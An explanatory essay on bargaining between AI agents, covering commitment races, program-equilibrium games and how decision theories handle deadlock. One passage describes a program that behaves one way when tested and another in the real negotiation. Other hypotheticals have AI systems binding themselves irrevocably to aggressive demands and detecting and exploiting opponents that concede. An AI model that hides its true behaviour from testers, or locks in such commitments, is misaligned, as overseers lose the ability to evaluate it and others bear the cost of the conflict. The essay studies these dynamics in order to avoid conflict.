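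He gives an example in which neither agent is trying to exploit anyone. Two AI systems think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and severely punish bullies. One counts any demand above Nash's solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and fight an all-out war. In the earlier division between the risk-neutral A and the risk-averse B, agents committed to their preferred solutions would destroy 100 units over a disagreement about fewer than five.

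Kokotajlo doesn't present this as the most likely outcome, and he says he is not certain that the problem is big. But he argues that the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on it.

### What AI changes

A human negotiator who swears never to accept less than 60 can change his mind when the talks are about to fail. Kokotajlo points out that an AI system could bind itself absolutely just by altering its code, and could prove more easily than a human that it had bound itself.

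A firm could also use an AI agent as the kind of delegate Schelling described, with instructions that nobody can change before the talks end. Schelling observed that a union dealing with many employers can stake its reputation on a single negotiation, because every other employer will hear of a concession. A firm that sent thousands of copies of an agent to bargain with different customers could have the same reason not to give way, in every negotiation at once.

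The time needed to verify a commitment may matter more than the time needed to make one. Suppose two AI agents exchange messages in milliseconds, but each needs a week to check the other's code. Until the check is complete, a claim to be bound is weak evidence, since a flexible agent would make the same claim. Each agent therefore has a week in which it can bind itself without knowing whether the other has already done so. Faster messaging does not shorten this delay, which plays the same role as Schelling's postal delay.

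If agents could check each other's commitments instantly, AI could make deadlock less likely. The first agent to bind itself would get 60 units, and the other would see this and take 40. The split would be unequal, and the race to commit first could use up resources, but the agents would not destroy the surplus through incompatible demands. AI agents might also be able to make their demands depend on the other agent's program, so they wouldn't have to commit blindly.

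The rules of the negotiation can also help when more than two parties take part. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* models parties that can announce a minimum share before each round. If every party has to consent, there is always an equilibrium that wastes part of the surplus, but if a majority is enough, every equilibrium is efficient. A plausible reason is that a party that commits to too large a share risks being left out of the majority.

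Evidence from human bargaining offers some reassurance. In Chlaß and Miettinen's *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (2025), people played ultimatum games over 12 euros. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first make a binding public commitment to a minimum share. A selfish responder should have insisted on 10 euros, but most asked for about half of the 12. In another version, both players could commit at the same time, and most again chose an even split. In the late rounds, both versions were almost 100 per cent efficient, while refusals remained common in the ordinary ultimatum game.

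So the power to commit does not have to cause deadlock, even when both sides have it and must use it at the same time. But Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain their results. An AI agent that cared only about its own share would have neither motive. It might still choose 50–50 if it expected everyone else to, but a negotiation over computing power or a successor's goals might not have such an obvious even split.

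Kokotajlo also considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society. He replies that some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against than people are and may care less about their reputations, particularly if they don't expect to meet other powerful agents. People also fight more often where there is no government to stop them, and the most powerful AI systems may be in that situation.

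### Would capable agents avoid the race?

Intelligent agents would probably see the danger, but they might not hold back. The agents in the 60–40 example had already included the chance of getting nothing in their calculations. Greater intelligence could raise or lower each agent's estimate of p, the probability that the other binds itself. Foresight helps if it leads both agents to put p above 20 per cent, because both then stay flexible. But an agent that expects this caution in the other has good reason to believe that p is low, so it binds itself.

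A commitment to be fair runs into the same difficulty. An agent might commit to accepting nothing less than 50, expecting others to see this and demand no more than 50. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* points out that an agent committed to a high demand can reason in the same way and expect the fair agent to adapt. If neither bases its decision on what the other has done, their demands will be incompatible. Policies that sometimes accept unfair offers can make this conflict less severe, but they don't guarantee that both sides will choose compatible policies.

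However, the same essay argues that fair demands are less risky than aggressive ones because more kinds of agents will accept them, and its author expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict most of the time. This seems reasonable, but it does not show that every powerful agent will find aggressive demands too risky, and two agents making such demands of each other would be enough for a disaster.

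Kokotajlo also discusses the objection that an AI system gullible enough to accept "commit now, before the others do" would accept many other silly arguments for acting in haste, and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. He hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it. The objection is weak because the argument for committing need not be silly. In the 60–40 example, an agent that put p at 0.1 would have given up five units of expected value by staying flexible.

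*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post on artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that agents don't need to hurry at all, because the main deadline is the moment when an agent reads the other's commitment. An agent could therefore think for as long as it liked and bind itself before looking. This would be a good defence against rash commitments. However, the two agents would still be making simultaneous demands, which can be incompatible even when neither agent is rash, as in the 60–40 example.

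The post therefore also proposes a milder punishment than refusing any deal. Each side commits to a share. If their demands overlap, each side reduces the other's share to the amount it was willing to leave, then destroys another half unit for every unit by which what it ends up with falls short of its own demand. Two agents that each commit to 51 units end up with 47 each instead of nothing, and two that each commit to 60 end up with 20 each. In the main example, this rule raises the threshold for binding from 0.2 to one-third, so the milder punishment limits the damage but makes binding more tempting.

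Within days, the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent with this policy could seemingly improve it by adding an exception under which it gives way to any opponent that committed without knowing about the exception. The exception can't have encouraged such an opponent to commit, so adding it appears to avoid a fight with no downside. But if agents reason this way, an opponent that commits early and in ignorance gets what it wants, so agents again have a reason to commit before thinking. The author then made the narrower claim that the milder punishment could stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

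*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* accepts part of a reader's suggestion that people could leave this unsolved problem to AI systems, which should be better at bargaining theory than their developers. Some questions can wait for more capable systems. But an early system might have to make important commitments before it has thought much about commitment races, and being good at other problems doesn't guarantee that it will handle this one well. Its developers might also build a bad bargaining policy into it.

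Some writers hope that a system could later act on the commitments a wiser version of itself would have made. This might save it from a careless commitment that it had left itself free to revise, though two such systems could still make incompatible demands. But if a system had truly bound itself in its first year to demand 60 units, it would still have to demand 60 after becoming wiser, because a commitment that it could drop on reflection would not have persuaded anyone to accept 40.

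## Negotiators that can read each other's decision procedures

An agent that has bound itself to demand 60 units will deadlock with any agent that has bound itself to demand more than 40. AI agents might be able to make conditional commitments instead, such as "I will accept 50 if your program shows that you will too". Game theorists study such commitments with program games, in which each player submits a computer program to act for them, and each program can read the other.

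*Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave the idea its standard form, although researchers had described similar games since the 1980s. The idea relies on the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read. Caspar Oesterheld, who researches cooperation between AI systems, said in episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026) that such program games are quite a literal model of how people might deploy AI. For example, a charity that used an AI system to decide its donations could publish the system's source code for others to read, which it couldn't do with a human negotiator.

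### Cooperation in a game played once

Oesterheld illustrates the idea with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player can take 1 for itself (defect) or give 3 to the other (cooperate). The table gives the first player's payoff.

| First player | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Defects | 4 | 1 |

If the players choose directly, both defect and get 1, as in any Prisoner's Dilemma between self-interested players. Now suppose they submit programs, and the first player submits this one: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." The second player has two options:

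- It can submit the same program. Each program finds that the other is identical, both cooperate, and the second player gets 3.
- It can submit a different program. The first player's program then defects, so the second player gets at most 1.

If one player submits this program, the other does best by submitting it too. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium in which both players cooperate, even though they play only once and no court enforces an agreement. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because neither player can get more than 1 against a program that always defects.

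An ordinary expected-utility maximiser has reason to cooperate here, without an unusual decision theory. If a player submits a different program, the other program reads it and defects as a result, so the player needs only to compare a payoff of 3 with a payoff of 1. This differs from the argument, made by some writers, that two very similar players should cooperate because each can expect the other to choose as it does.

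This program is fragile because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Oesterheld points out that an extra space in one of two such programs would make them defect against each other. Writing the same rule in a different order, as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate", would have the same effect. Two developers who had never spoken to each other would be very unlikely to submit identical files.

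### Proofs and simulations

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. At first it seems that two FairBots might get stuck, each waiting for proof about the other. They cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. It says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the system can also prove the statement itself. The argument has four steps:

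1. If there is a proof that the first FairBot cooperates, the second will find it and cooperate. The same holds with the roles reversed.
2. Therefore, if there is a proof that both cooperate, both will cooperate.
3. The formal system can prove step 2 from the text of the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove that both cooperate. Both programs find the proofs they need and cooperate.

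FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as its formal system proves only true statements. It can cooperate with a FairBot written in another programming language, because its decision depends on what the other program will do rather than how the code is written.

But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which earns it 3 when it could have earned 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects before it cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against programs that always cooperate. So when programs can read each other, an agent that concedes too easily may attract opponents designed to exploit it.

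It may be impossible to prove much about a large neural network. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that simulates the other program instead of proving things about it. With a small probability, say 5 per cent, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates what the other program would do against it and copies the result. If two such programs meet, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on. Each simulation has a 5 per cent chance of ending the chain, so the chain contains 19 simulations on average. The last one cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players get 3. A program that always defects would get only 1.15 on average, because Oesterheld's program would cooperate with it 5 per cent of the time.

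*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that proof-based and simulation-based programs can also cooperate with each other. Simulation becomes harder with three or more players, because the number of simulations can grow without end if each program simulates two others. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) solve this in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* by having each program choose in advance how many levels to simulate and assign fewer levels to the programs it simulates.

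### Programs that behave unexpectedly

Even players who can read both programs may find it hard to predict the outcome. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares two programs that search for proofs up to a fixed length. The lenient program cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. The strict program, a version of FairBot, defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate.

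If the limit on proof length is high enough, two lenient programs defect and two strict programs cooperate, the opposite of what one might expect. The lenient programs would defect if they found a proof that they will defect. By a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, such a proof therefore exists, and they find it. Two strict programs find a proof of cooperation in the same way. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two strict programs would do, and about 95 per cent wrongly guessed that the search for a proof would fail.

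The limit on proof length also matters. A lenient program that can only search proofs of up to 10 characters cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short. If the limit is a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. Two lenient programs with very low limits would cooperate, but an upgrade that let them search further would make them defect against each other, so more intelligence would leave both worse off.

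Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions could use the circular reasoning of the strict programs. Suppose each of two institutions has a policy of cooperating once it knows the other will, and has inspected the other's rules and staff. A signed statement predicting that both will cooperate could then be enough to make them do so, without a contract.

They guessed, but could not prove, that when a strict program meets a lenient one, the strict one defects and the lenient one cooperates. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved this for one proof system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, and had a computer check the proof. In Oesterheld's version of the game, the strict program would get 4 and the lenient one nothing.

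Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in an exercise that Critch and colleagues had labelled easy. The exercise concerns a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will defect". The published answer was that this program and one that always cooperates would both cooperate. But in formal logic, a statement like "if I cooperate, then..." counts as true whenever the program does not cooperate. A proof that the program will defect therefore also proves the statement that triggers defection, so the prediction is self-fulfilling. A program meant to protect itself from exploitation ends up exploiting a harmless opponent. If specialists can misjudge a program a few lines long, developers could easily misjudge a negotiating policy for an advanced AI system.

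### Too many possible agreements

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games: any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what that player can guarantee itself whatever the others do. As with conditional disclosure, each program plays its part if the other player has submitted the expected program, and otherwise punishes that player.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player can always secure 1 by defecting. Suppose one program always cooperates with its expected partner, while the partner cooperates only half the time. The first player gets 1.5 on average and the second gets 3.5. This is an equilibrium, because the first player would get at most 1 by submitting anything else. The reverse arrangement and full cooperation, with 3 each, are also equilibria. None of these three outcomes is better for both players than another. Reading each other's programs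 solves the problem of trust, but the players now have to bargain over which equilibrium to choose, a problem the original game did not have.

In the ordinary Nash demand game, every split of the full 100 units is an equilibrium. Letting players use programs that can read each other adds many equilibria that waste part of the surplus. Suppose one program demands 30 units and the other demands 20, and each demands all 100 if it meets an unexpected program. Half the surplus goes unclaimed, but a player who switches to a program that asks for more ends up with nothing.

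Practical limits on the programs don't single out a fair division either. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* proves a similar folk theorem for programs whose payoffs shrink the longer they compute. Cooper and colleagues show that simulation-based programs can also reach nearly all these outcomes if they share a source of random numbers. Without it they can reach fewer, for technical reasons unrelated to fairness.

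Competition between programs might help the players settle on an outcome. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the more successful kinds becoming more common. Every population they sampled reached full cooperation. This is encouraging, but in their game full cooperation was the only efficient outcome that treated both players equally, and the programs could choose only whether to cooperate.

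*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives an example of how agents can deadlock even though their programs can read each other. Two people's AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, the second slot is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, neither person gets anything.

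Suppose the first person thinks the second might submit this program: "Choose slot 1 if the other program always chooses slot 1. Otherwise, choose slot 2." The best reply is a program that always chooses slot 1, which earns 3. But the second person may instead have submitted a program that always chooses slot 2. The first person could get 1 for certain by always choosing slot 2, so insisting on slot 1 is worthwhile if the chance that the second person submitted the flexible program is more than one in three. If the second person reasons in the same way, both submit programs that insist on their preferred slot regardless of the other program, and they never meet, even though each program could read the other.

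### Before the programs meet

Most work on program games assumes that the players submit their programs simultaneously and are in equilibrium. In DiGiovanni's model, two agents called Alice and Bob can act at different times and can be wrong about each other. The model has two phases. In the first, each agent can do three kinds of things:

- It can bind itself, either to a complete program or to a partial rule, such as never accepting less than 50 per cent. It can also hand its later decisions to a successor.
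- It can open or close information channels that would tell it what the other agent has committed to. One such channel might be a server that both agents trust.
- It can prepare, for instance by thinking about strategy or by developing better ways to make and verify commitments.

The second phase begins once each agent knows which single program the other has committed to. The programs then exchange demands and state what they will do if the talks fail. They either agree on a division or lock in incompatible demands.

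In a simple example from DiGiovanni, Alice's program demands all 100 units if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in. Otherwise it accepts no less than 50, and it fights if the two sides disagree. Bob would get nothing if his program always gave in eventually, and half if it held out for 50. If it held out for 60, there would be a fight.

As in a commitment race, an agent may prefer not to learn what the other has done. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she is bound to it. If she stops receiving information about Bob's actions and shows him that she has, he has less reason to commit to a high demand in the meantime, because the demand can't influence her. But Bob may stop receiving information about Alice's actions for the same reason.

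The model leaves out private information and assumes that every commitment is fully credible. It also leaves out reputation, because only two agents interact at a time. Any deadlock in the model must therefore come from how the agents choose their commitments.

### Two remedies that Alice can exploit

In DiGiovanni's model, Bob has two obvious ways to try to avoid incompatible demands. He could find out what Alice's program will demand before he chooses his own, or he could write a program that lowers its demand if the two demands clash. DiGiovanni argues that neither is reliable, because if Bob uses either one, Alice can gain by demanding more.

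Suppose Alice registers her program on the trusted server, and Bob can read it before he commits. If he reads it, he will probably adjust his demand to fit hers. Alice can anticipate this and add a clause to her program: "If Bob read this before committing, demand 90. Otherwise, demand 50." Once Bob has read the program, his best choice is to accept 10 units.

If Bob suspects that there is such a clause, he may prefer not to look. Suppose he expects to get 10 by looking, but could instead commit to a demand of 50 without looking. The blind demand is better for him if it has more than a 20 per cent chance of being compatible with Alice's, so he could rationally accept a risk of deadlock of almost 80 per cent.

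Alice also loses if Bob commits blindly and their demands clash, so she might do better to promise restraint. If she promised to demand no more than 60 units if Bob looked at her program, he could be sure of getting 40 by looking. He would then commit blindly to demanding 50 only if he thought the chance of success was above 80 per cent. But Bob has to learn about this promise without looking at her program, so Alice would have to publish it separately, as one of the partial commitments the model allows. Bob would also have to be willing to read it.

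Bob's other remedy is to commit without looking, but to a program that can back down. The program might first demand 60, then accept whatever Alice has left if that clashes with her demand. Alice can respond with a similar clause: "If Bob's program lowers its demand after a clash, demand 90." Bob again gets 10 units.

He could limit his losses by never going below 40, but his program would then deadlock with any program committed to demanding 70. Renegotiation programs, which look for a better outcome after a clash, are designed to avoid this problem by not rewarding an opponent for raising its demand in response.

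The argument shows only that an agent can lose part of its share by being willing to adjust, which gives it a reason to be less willing. DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that deadlock is inevitable or that Bob should always take the risk. Bob might reasonably prefer a small share to a dangerous fight, or expect Alice to reason so much like him that their demands will match.

### What Alice has to detect

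The argument is strongest if Alice can tell which kind of Bob she is facing. Suppose some Bobs will accept whatever she leaves them, while the others have committed to demanding 50. If she can tell them apart, she can demand 90 from the first kind and 50 from the second, so she gains from the first kind without risking anything with the second.

If she can't tell which Bobs will adjust, she has to make the same demand of all of them. Demanding 50 always earns her 50. Demanding 90 earns her 90 from the Bobs who adjust and nothing from the rest, so it is better on average only if more than about 56 per cent of them adjust.

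Alice can benefit from an imperfect test. Suppose one Bob in ten adjusts, and her test identifies 90 per cent of those who do. She gains 40 extra units for each one she identifies and loses 50 for each stubborn Bob she mistakes for one who adjusts. The test is worth using if it misidentifies fewer than 8 per cent of the stubborn Bobs. If half of all Bobs adjusted, it would be worth using if it misidentified fewer than 72 per cent.

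Bob might be able to read Alice's program in secret, either because the server keeps no record of who has read it or because he gets a copy from somebody else. Alice's clause could not then detect that he had read it. But if she expected most Bobs to read it secretly, she could demand 90 from everyone, and a Bob who had not read it would deadlock with her. Secret access would therefore protect Bob best when Alice thought it was rare.

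Bob would find it much harder to hide his program's willingness to back down, because the arrangement depends on Alice's program being able to read his. Her program could simulate his program's responses to demands of 90, 80 and 70 and then make the highest demand that his accepted, without having to find the relevant lines of code. The example program in DiGiovanni's model does something similar when it looks for a proof that Bob will give in.

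Bob could try to write a program that concealed how it would respond. For instance, if Alice could only test it on sample demands, it might refuse to back down in every test and then back down in the real negotiation. But the same kind of concealment would let a program cooperate in every test and then defect in the real game. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change what their programs do without the other noticing, program games have no pure equilibrium outcomes beyond those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players would defect again. In the division of 100 units, they would again make simultaneous demands, with neither player able to make their demand depend on the other's.

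## Whether a shared theory of rationality leads to a shared division

If Alice and Bob can't safely react to each other's programs, they might still make compatible demands by thinking alike. Two very capable AI agents might work out the same division, each knowing that the other would, just as two students who solve the same equation in separate rooms get the same answer. DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* treats this as a third way for Bob to avoid a clash. The other two are reading Alice's program first and writing a program that backs down.

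The argument has five steps:

1. Any agent capable enough to enter a high-stakes bargain will have found the most effective way to reason about bargaining.
2. There is only one such way, so all these agents reason alike.
3. Each agent knows this.
4. An agent that is choosing its demand can therefore expect the other to make the same choice.
5. If both insist on 60 units, they get nothing. If both ask for 50, they get 50 each. Both therefore ask for 50.

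If all five steps hold, the agents can avoid deadlock without exchanging messages. The fourth step is controversial even when the two agents are exact copies.

### Exact copies

Suppose two copies of one program, with the same memories and evidence, are in separate rooms and each demands a share of 100 units. If the program uses no randomness, both copies must make the same demand. Decision theories differ on how each copy should account for this when choosing its demand.

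- Causal decision theory compares options by what they would cause. One copy's demand has no effect on the other's, so the agent treats the other demand as already fixed, though unknown.
- Evidential decision theory compares options by how good the outcome would probably be, given that the agent had chosen them. A demand of 60 is near-certain evidence that the copy is also demanding 60.
- Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, treats a decision as the output of a procedure and asks which output would be best wherever that procedure runs. Both copies run it, so an output of 60 means two demands for 60.

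Evidential and functional agents both demand 50 here, because demanding less wastes units and demanding more leaves them with nothing. A causal agent's demand depends on what it expects its copy to demand. If it is sure its copy will demand 50, it demands 50 too. It can't consistently expect 40, because it would then demand 60 and so would its copy. Causal copies can therefore settle on 50, but their theory doesn't imply that they should expect it.

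The theories differ more sharply in the earlier example, where each agent either binds itself to demanding 60 or stays flexible. Two flexible agents get 50 each, a flexible agent that meets a bound one gets 40, and two bound agents get nothing. Copies that follow evidential or functional decision theory stay flexible. A causal agent that expects its copy to stay flexible would gain 10 units by binding itself, and one that expects its copy to bind itself should stay flexible. Since the copy reasons the same way, neither expectation can be right. If the copies can randomise separately, their only consistent policy is the earlier equilibrium in which each binds itself a fifth of the time, which gives each an average of 48 units instead of 50.

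Evidential and functional agents can also disagree. Suppose Alice runs an accurate simulation of Bob, finds that he would accept 40, and commits to demanding 60. An evidential Bob who sees her demand takes the 40, because nothing he does now is evidence that she asked for less. A functional Bob also considers what his decision procedure should have done in the simulation. Refusing there would have led Alice to ask for 50, so he refuses.

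Causal theorists deny that agents should cooperate just because they are alike. Identical rational players will reach a symmetric outcome, but *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory* objects that having each player act as if it were choosing among symmetric outcomes turns a conclusion of the analysis into an assumption about behaviour. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that causal theorists and their opponents are partly answering different questions. A causal agent could agree that it would be good to commit in advance to staying flexible, if its copy would then do the same, and still deny that staying flexible is the best choice when it later decides on its own.

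### Agents that are only partly alike

Few bargainers will be exact copies, but a partial likeness may be enough to make them careful. Suppose an evidential agent thinks there is a chance c that the other agent's choice will match its own. If the choices aren't linked, it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other binds itself. Then

- binding is worth 54(1 − c), because a match leaves it with nothing;
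- staying flexible is worth 50c + 49(1 − c).

Staying flexible is better once c is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Above 1/6, it is better even for an agent that is sure every unlike agent will give way. This strengthens the argument, since caution doesn't require all capable agents to think alike.

However, the agent has to estimate c given what it knows about its own reasons. Suppose it is inclined to bind itself because nine in ten of its past opponents gave way. This inclination is evidence about the present opponent only if that opponent has had similar experiences. Philosophers call this reasoning the tickle defence. DiGiovanni's earlier essay *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* uses it to argue that everyday choices rarely have the kind of link that evidential and functional agents rely on.

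The same essay points out that sharing a decision theory is much less than sharing a decision procedure, the whole process that takes an agent from evidence to choice. Two agents can use the same theory and still differ in several ways.

Two agents that share a theory of rationality may still start with different beliefs. Suppose one initially thinks that 5 per cent of other agents bind themselves, and the other thinks that 15 per cent do. Neither can assume that its own reasoning reproduces the other's. If each treats the other's choice as independent of its own, both bind themselves, because both estimates are below the threshold of 20 per cent.

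Agents that share a theory of rationality may still model the problem differently. For instance, the risk-neutral A and the risk-averse B might both look for the fair agreement that any reasonable agent would choose. If A thinks this is Nash's solution and B thinks it is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, they still make incompatible demands.

DiGiovanni adds that the agents may also have different evidence. Even exact copies of a program can disagree. If one has negotiated mostly with partners who split equally and the other mostly with partners who let it have 60, the first demands 50 and the second 60.

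DiGiovanni expects rational agents to fall into several clusters of similar agents rather than all share one way of reasoning, and to predict each other accurately only within a cluster. If there were twenty equally common clusters, c would be 5 per cent for an agent that met a random opponent. In the calculation above, binding would then be worth about 51 units and flexibility about 49. Two agents from different clusters would therefore both bind themselves and get nothing, even though each had allowed for the chance that the other came from its own cluster.

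### Updateless agents

The two copies with different records could avoid clashing by ignoring the records. Before seeing any records, they had the same beliefs and would have chosen the same policy, such as "demand 50 whatever the records show". An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before receiving its current information.

A thought experiment called counterfactual mugging shows how unusual this is. Somebody tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask an agent for 10 units. If it lands tails, they give the agent 100 units, but only if they predict that it would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 45 units on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying loses 10 units, so most agents would refuse, but an updateless agent still pays.

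An updateless agent is hard to coerce in a negotiation. An ordinary agent that learns of a binding demand for 60 takes the remaining 40. An updateless agent asks which policy would have been best before it learned of the demand. If a policy of refusing would have discouraged such demands, it refuses. Some writers have therefore suggested that commitment races won't trouble superintelligent agents, because they will all be updateless and won't need to rush to bind themselves.

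*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* replies that two updateless agents are again playing Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Suppose Alice and Bob each started out believing there was a 10 per cent chance that the other would bind itself, and that binding was the best policy for both given those beliefs. They can now read each other's commitments and see exactly how the talks will fail, but neither changes its demand, because each chose a policy of ignoring what the other had demanded. Their commitments are again simultaneous in effect, whatever order they act in.

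Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* describes a more general trade-off. An agent that lets its actions depend on new information can respond well to what it learns, but others may exploit this dependence. No rule for when to allow this dependence works for every set of beliefs, so agents with different starting beliefs may adopt policies that clash.

Yudkowsky answered in a comment that updatelessness doesn't mean refusing to learn. An updateless agent can look at anything, because it reacts to the information as its past self would have wanted. He thinks a rational agent should never have to stay ignorant unless a perverse opponent punishes it for learning, and that the opponent should lose by punishing it. Soto agrees that updateless agents can learn freely, but says the problem is whether they should act on what they learn.

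Yudkowsky's reply works well when only one side is updateless. Alice's clause "if Bob read this before committing, demand 90" helps her only if Bob gives in, and an updateless Bob who had chosen to refuse such demands wouldn't give in. An ordinary Alice who knew this would drop the clause. But an updateless Alice would choose her policy based on her starting beliefs about what Bobs are like. If she started out believing that most of them give in, she might keep the clause even after learning that this one doesn't.

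So updatelessness can make up for differences in evidence, but not for differences in starting beliefs. Soto knows of no convincing argument that most superintelligent agents would converge on beliefs, or on ideas of fairness, that let them coordinate. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* notes that responding to new information works well in the vast majority of decisions, so in practice an agent may find it hard to stop doing so in a critical negotiation, and even harder to convince its opponent that it has stopped.

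A reader of Soto's essay proposed a compromise: agents should ignore observations when choosing a policy but always act on the results of their own calculations. They would then have no reason to avoid thinking, so they wouldn't rush into commitments they barely understood. The reader accepted that agents would sometimes do worse by following this rule. Soto doubts that what an agent observes can be sharply distinguished from what it calculates. He also notes that other agents might not follow the rule. If Bob gives way whenever he calculates that Alice has committed herself, Alice can gain by committing herself and leaving him to work it out. Still, he thinks almost all deliberation is probably safe in practice, which suggests the worst commitment races may be uncommon.

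### Rational agents outside equilibrium

The convergence argument can also be made without unusual decision theories. Suppose Alice and Bob have common knowledge of rationality, meaning that both are rational, both know this, both know that they know it, and so on. It might seem that each could then predict what the other will do and choose the best reply, which would put them in a Nash equilibrium.

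Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, and Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, showed that a shared theory of rationality doesn't necessarily lead to a shared division. Common knowledge of rationality rules out any strategy that isn't a best reply to some belief about what the other player will do. It then rules out any strategy that isn't a best reply to some belief about the remaining strategies, and so on. They call the surviving strategies rationalizable, and Bernheim argues that rationality alone can't exclude any of them.

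In the Nash demand game, every demand survives. Alice can reason like this:

- I demand 60, because I expect Bob to demand 40.
- Bob will demand 40, because he expects me to demand 60.
- He expects me to demand 60, because he knows that I expect him to demand 40.

The chain can continue forever, with somebody making a best reply at every step. Bob can follow the same chain with the names reversed, so he also demands 60. Both get nothing, although both are rational and neither doubts the other's rationality at any level.

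This doesn't require certainty. If Alice thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that Bob will demand 40 and a 10 per cent chance that he will demand 60, demanding 60 has an expected value of 54 units for her, compared with 45 for demanding 50 and 40 for demanding 40. Pearce also considers players who are known to be cautious, meaning that they never completely rule out any of the other's possible choices. In the demand game, this eliminates only the demands for nothing and for everything.

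Pearce points out that one player can deduce the other's choice by imagining being in the other's position only if exactly one choice there is rational. The usual argument mistakenly assumes this, and the second step of the convergence argument makes the same assumption. Pearce also thought these questions mattered most where there are no precedents, such as in a nuclear war, or where new technology makes past behaviour a poor guide. A bargain between AI systems over the goals of their successor fits both descriptions.

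Alice and Bob might try to fix this by making their beliefs about each other common knowledge too. DiGiovanni quotes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who argued in 1995 that such common knowledge is implausible and wouldn't guarantee correct expectations if the beliefs were initially inconsistent. If Alice announces that she expects Bob to demand 40, and Bob announces that he expects her to demand 40, they learn that their expectations conflict, but at least one of them still has to change their mind.

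This work belongs to epistemic game theory, which studies what players know and believe about each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* describes the field as broadly Bayesian, in that players treat uncertainty about one another like any other uncertainty. Stalnaker (1996) likewise holds in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* that other people's actions, like natural disasters, are "just facts about an uncertain world", and that deciding in their presence needs no special kind of rationality. On this view, predicting whether two AI agents will deadlock means asking what they are likely to believe about each other, and why.

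### Learning what the other will do

Even if Alice can't deduce Bob's demand, she might learn to predict it. Suppose they divide 100 units every day. Alice thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that Bob is soft, which means that he demands 40 on nine days out of ten and 60 otherwise. She thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that he is hard, which means that he demands 60 on nine days out of ten and 40 otherwise. This gives an 82 per cent chance that he will demand 40 on the first day, so she demands 60 and expects to get about 49 units on average.

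If Bob demands 60, both get nothing that day. Alice now thinks he is equally likely to be soft or hard. Demanding 60 is now worth only 30 units to her, so she switches to demanding 40. After Bob demands 60 a second time, she is 90 per cent sure that he is hard.

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) proved a general result of this kind for infinitely repeated games. If players start with beliefs compatible with the strategies the others actually use, and update those beliefs by the rules of probability, they eventually predict future play accurately. Players who know their own payoffs and maximise expected utility then end up playing a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

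Compatible beliefs needn't be accurate, but they must not rule out what can happen. If Alice had been certain that Bob was soft, she would have had to treat each demand of 60 as a coincidence and would never have learned otherwise. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach. They might learn to expect a 90–10 split as easily as an equal one.

For agents that trade with each other thousands of times, this is good evidence that deadlocks will become less common. Losing one day's surplus hardly matters over a thousand days. But if Alice and Bob bargain only once, over who controls a data centre or what a successor should value, Alice learns about her mistake only after the surplus is lost.

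Alice might learn about Bob from his earlier negotiations with other agents. DiGiovanni doubts this would be enough. Bob based those earlier decisions on what he believed about others at the time, and his beliefs have probably changed since. The stakes may also have been much lower, and a court or government may have restrained him. Alice has to decide how far his record applies to the new situation, and she can't learn that from the record itself. She and Bob may also have reasons not to learn too much about each other before they commit.

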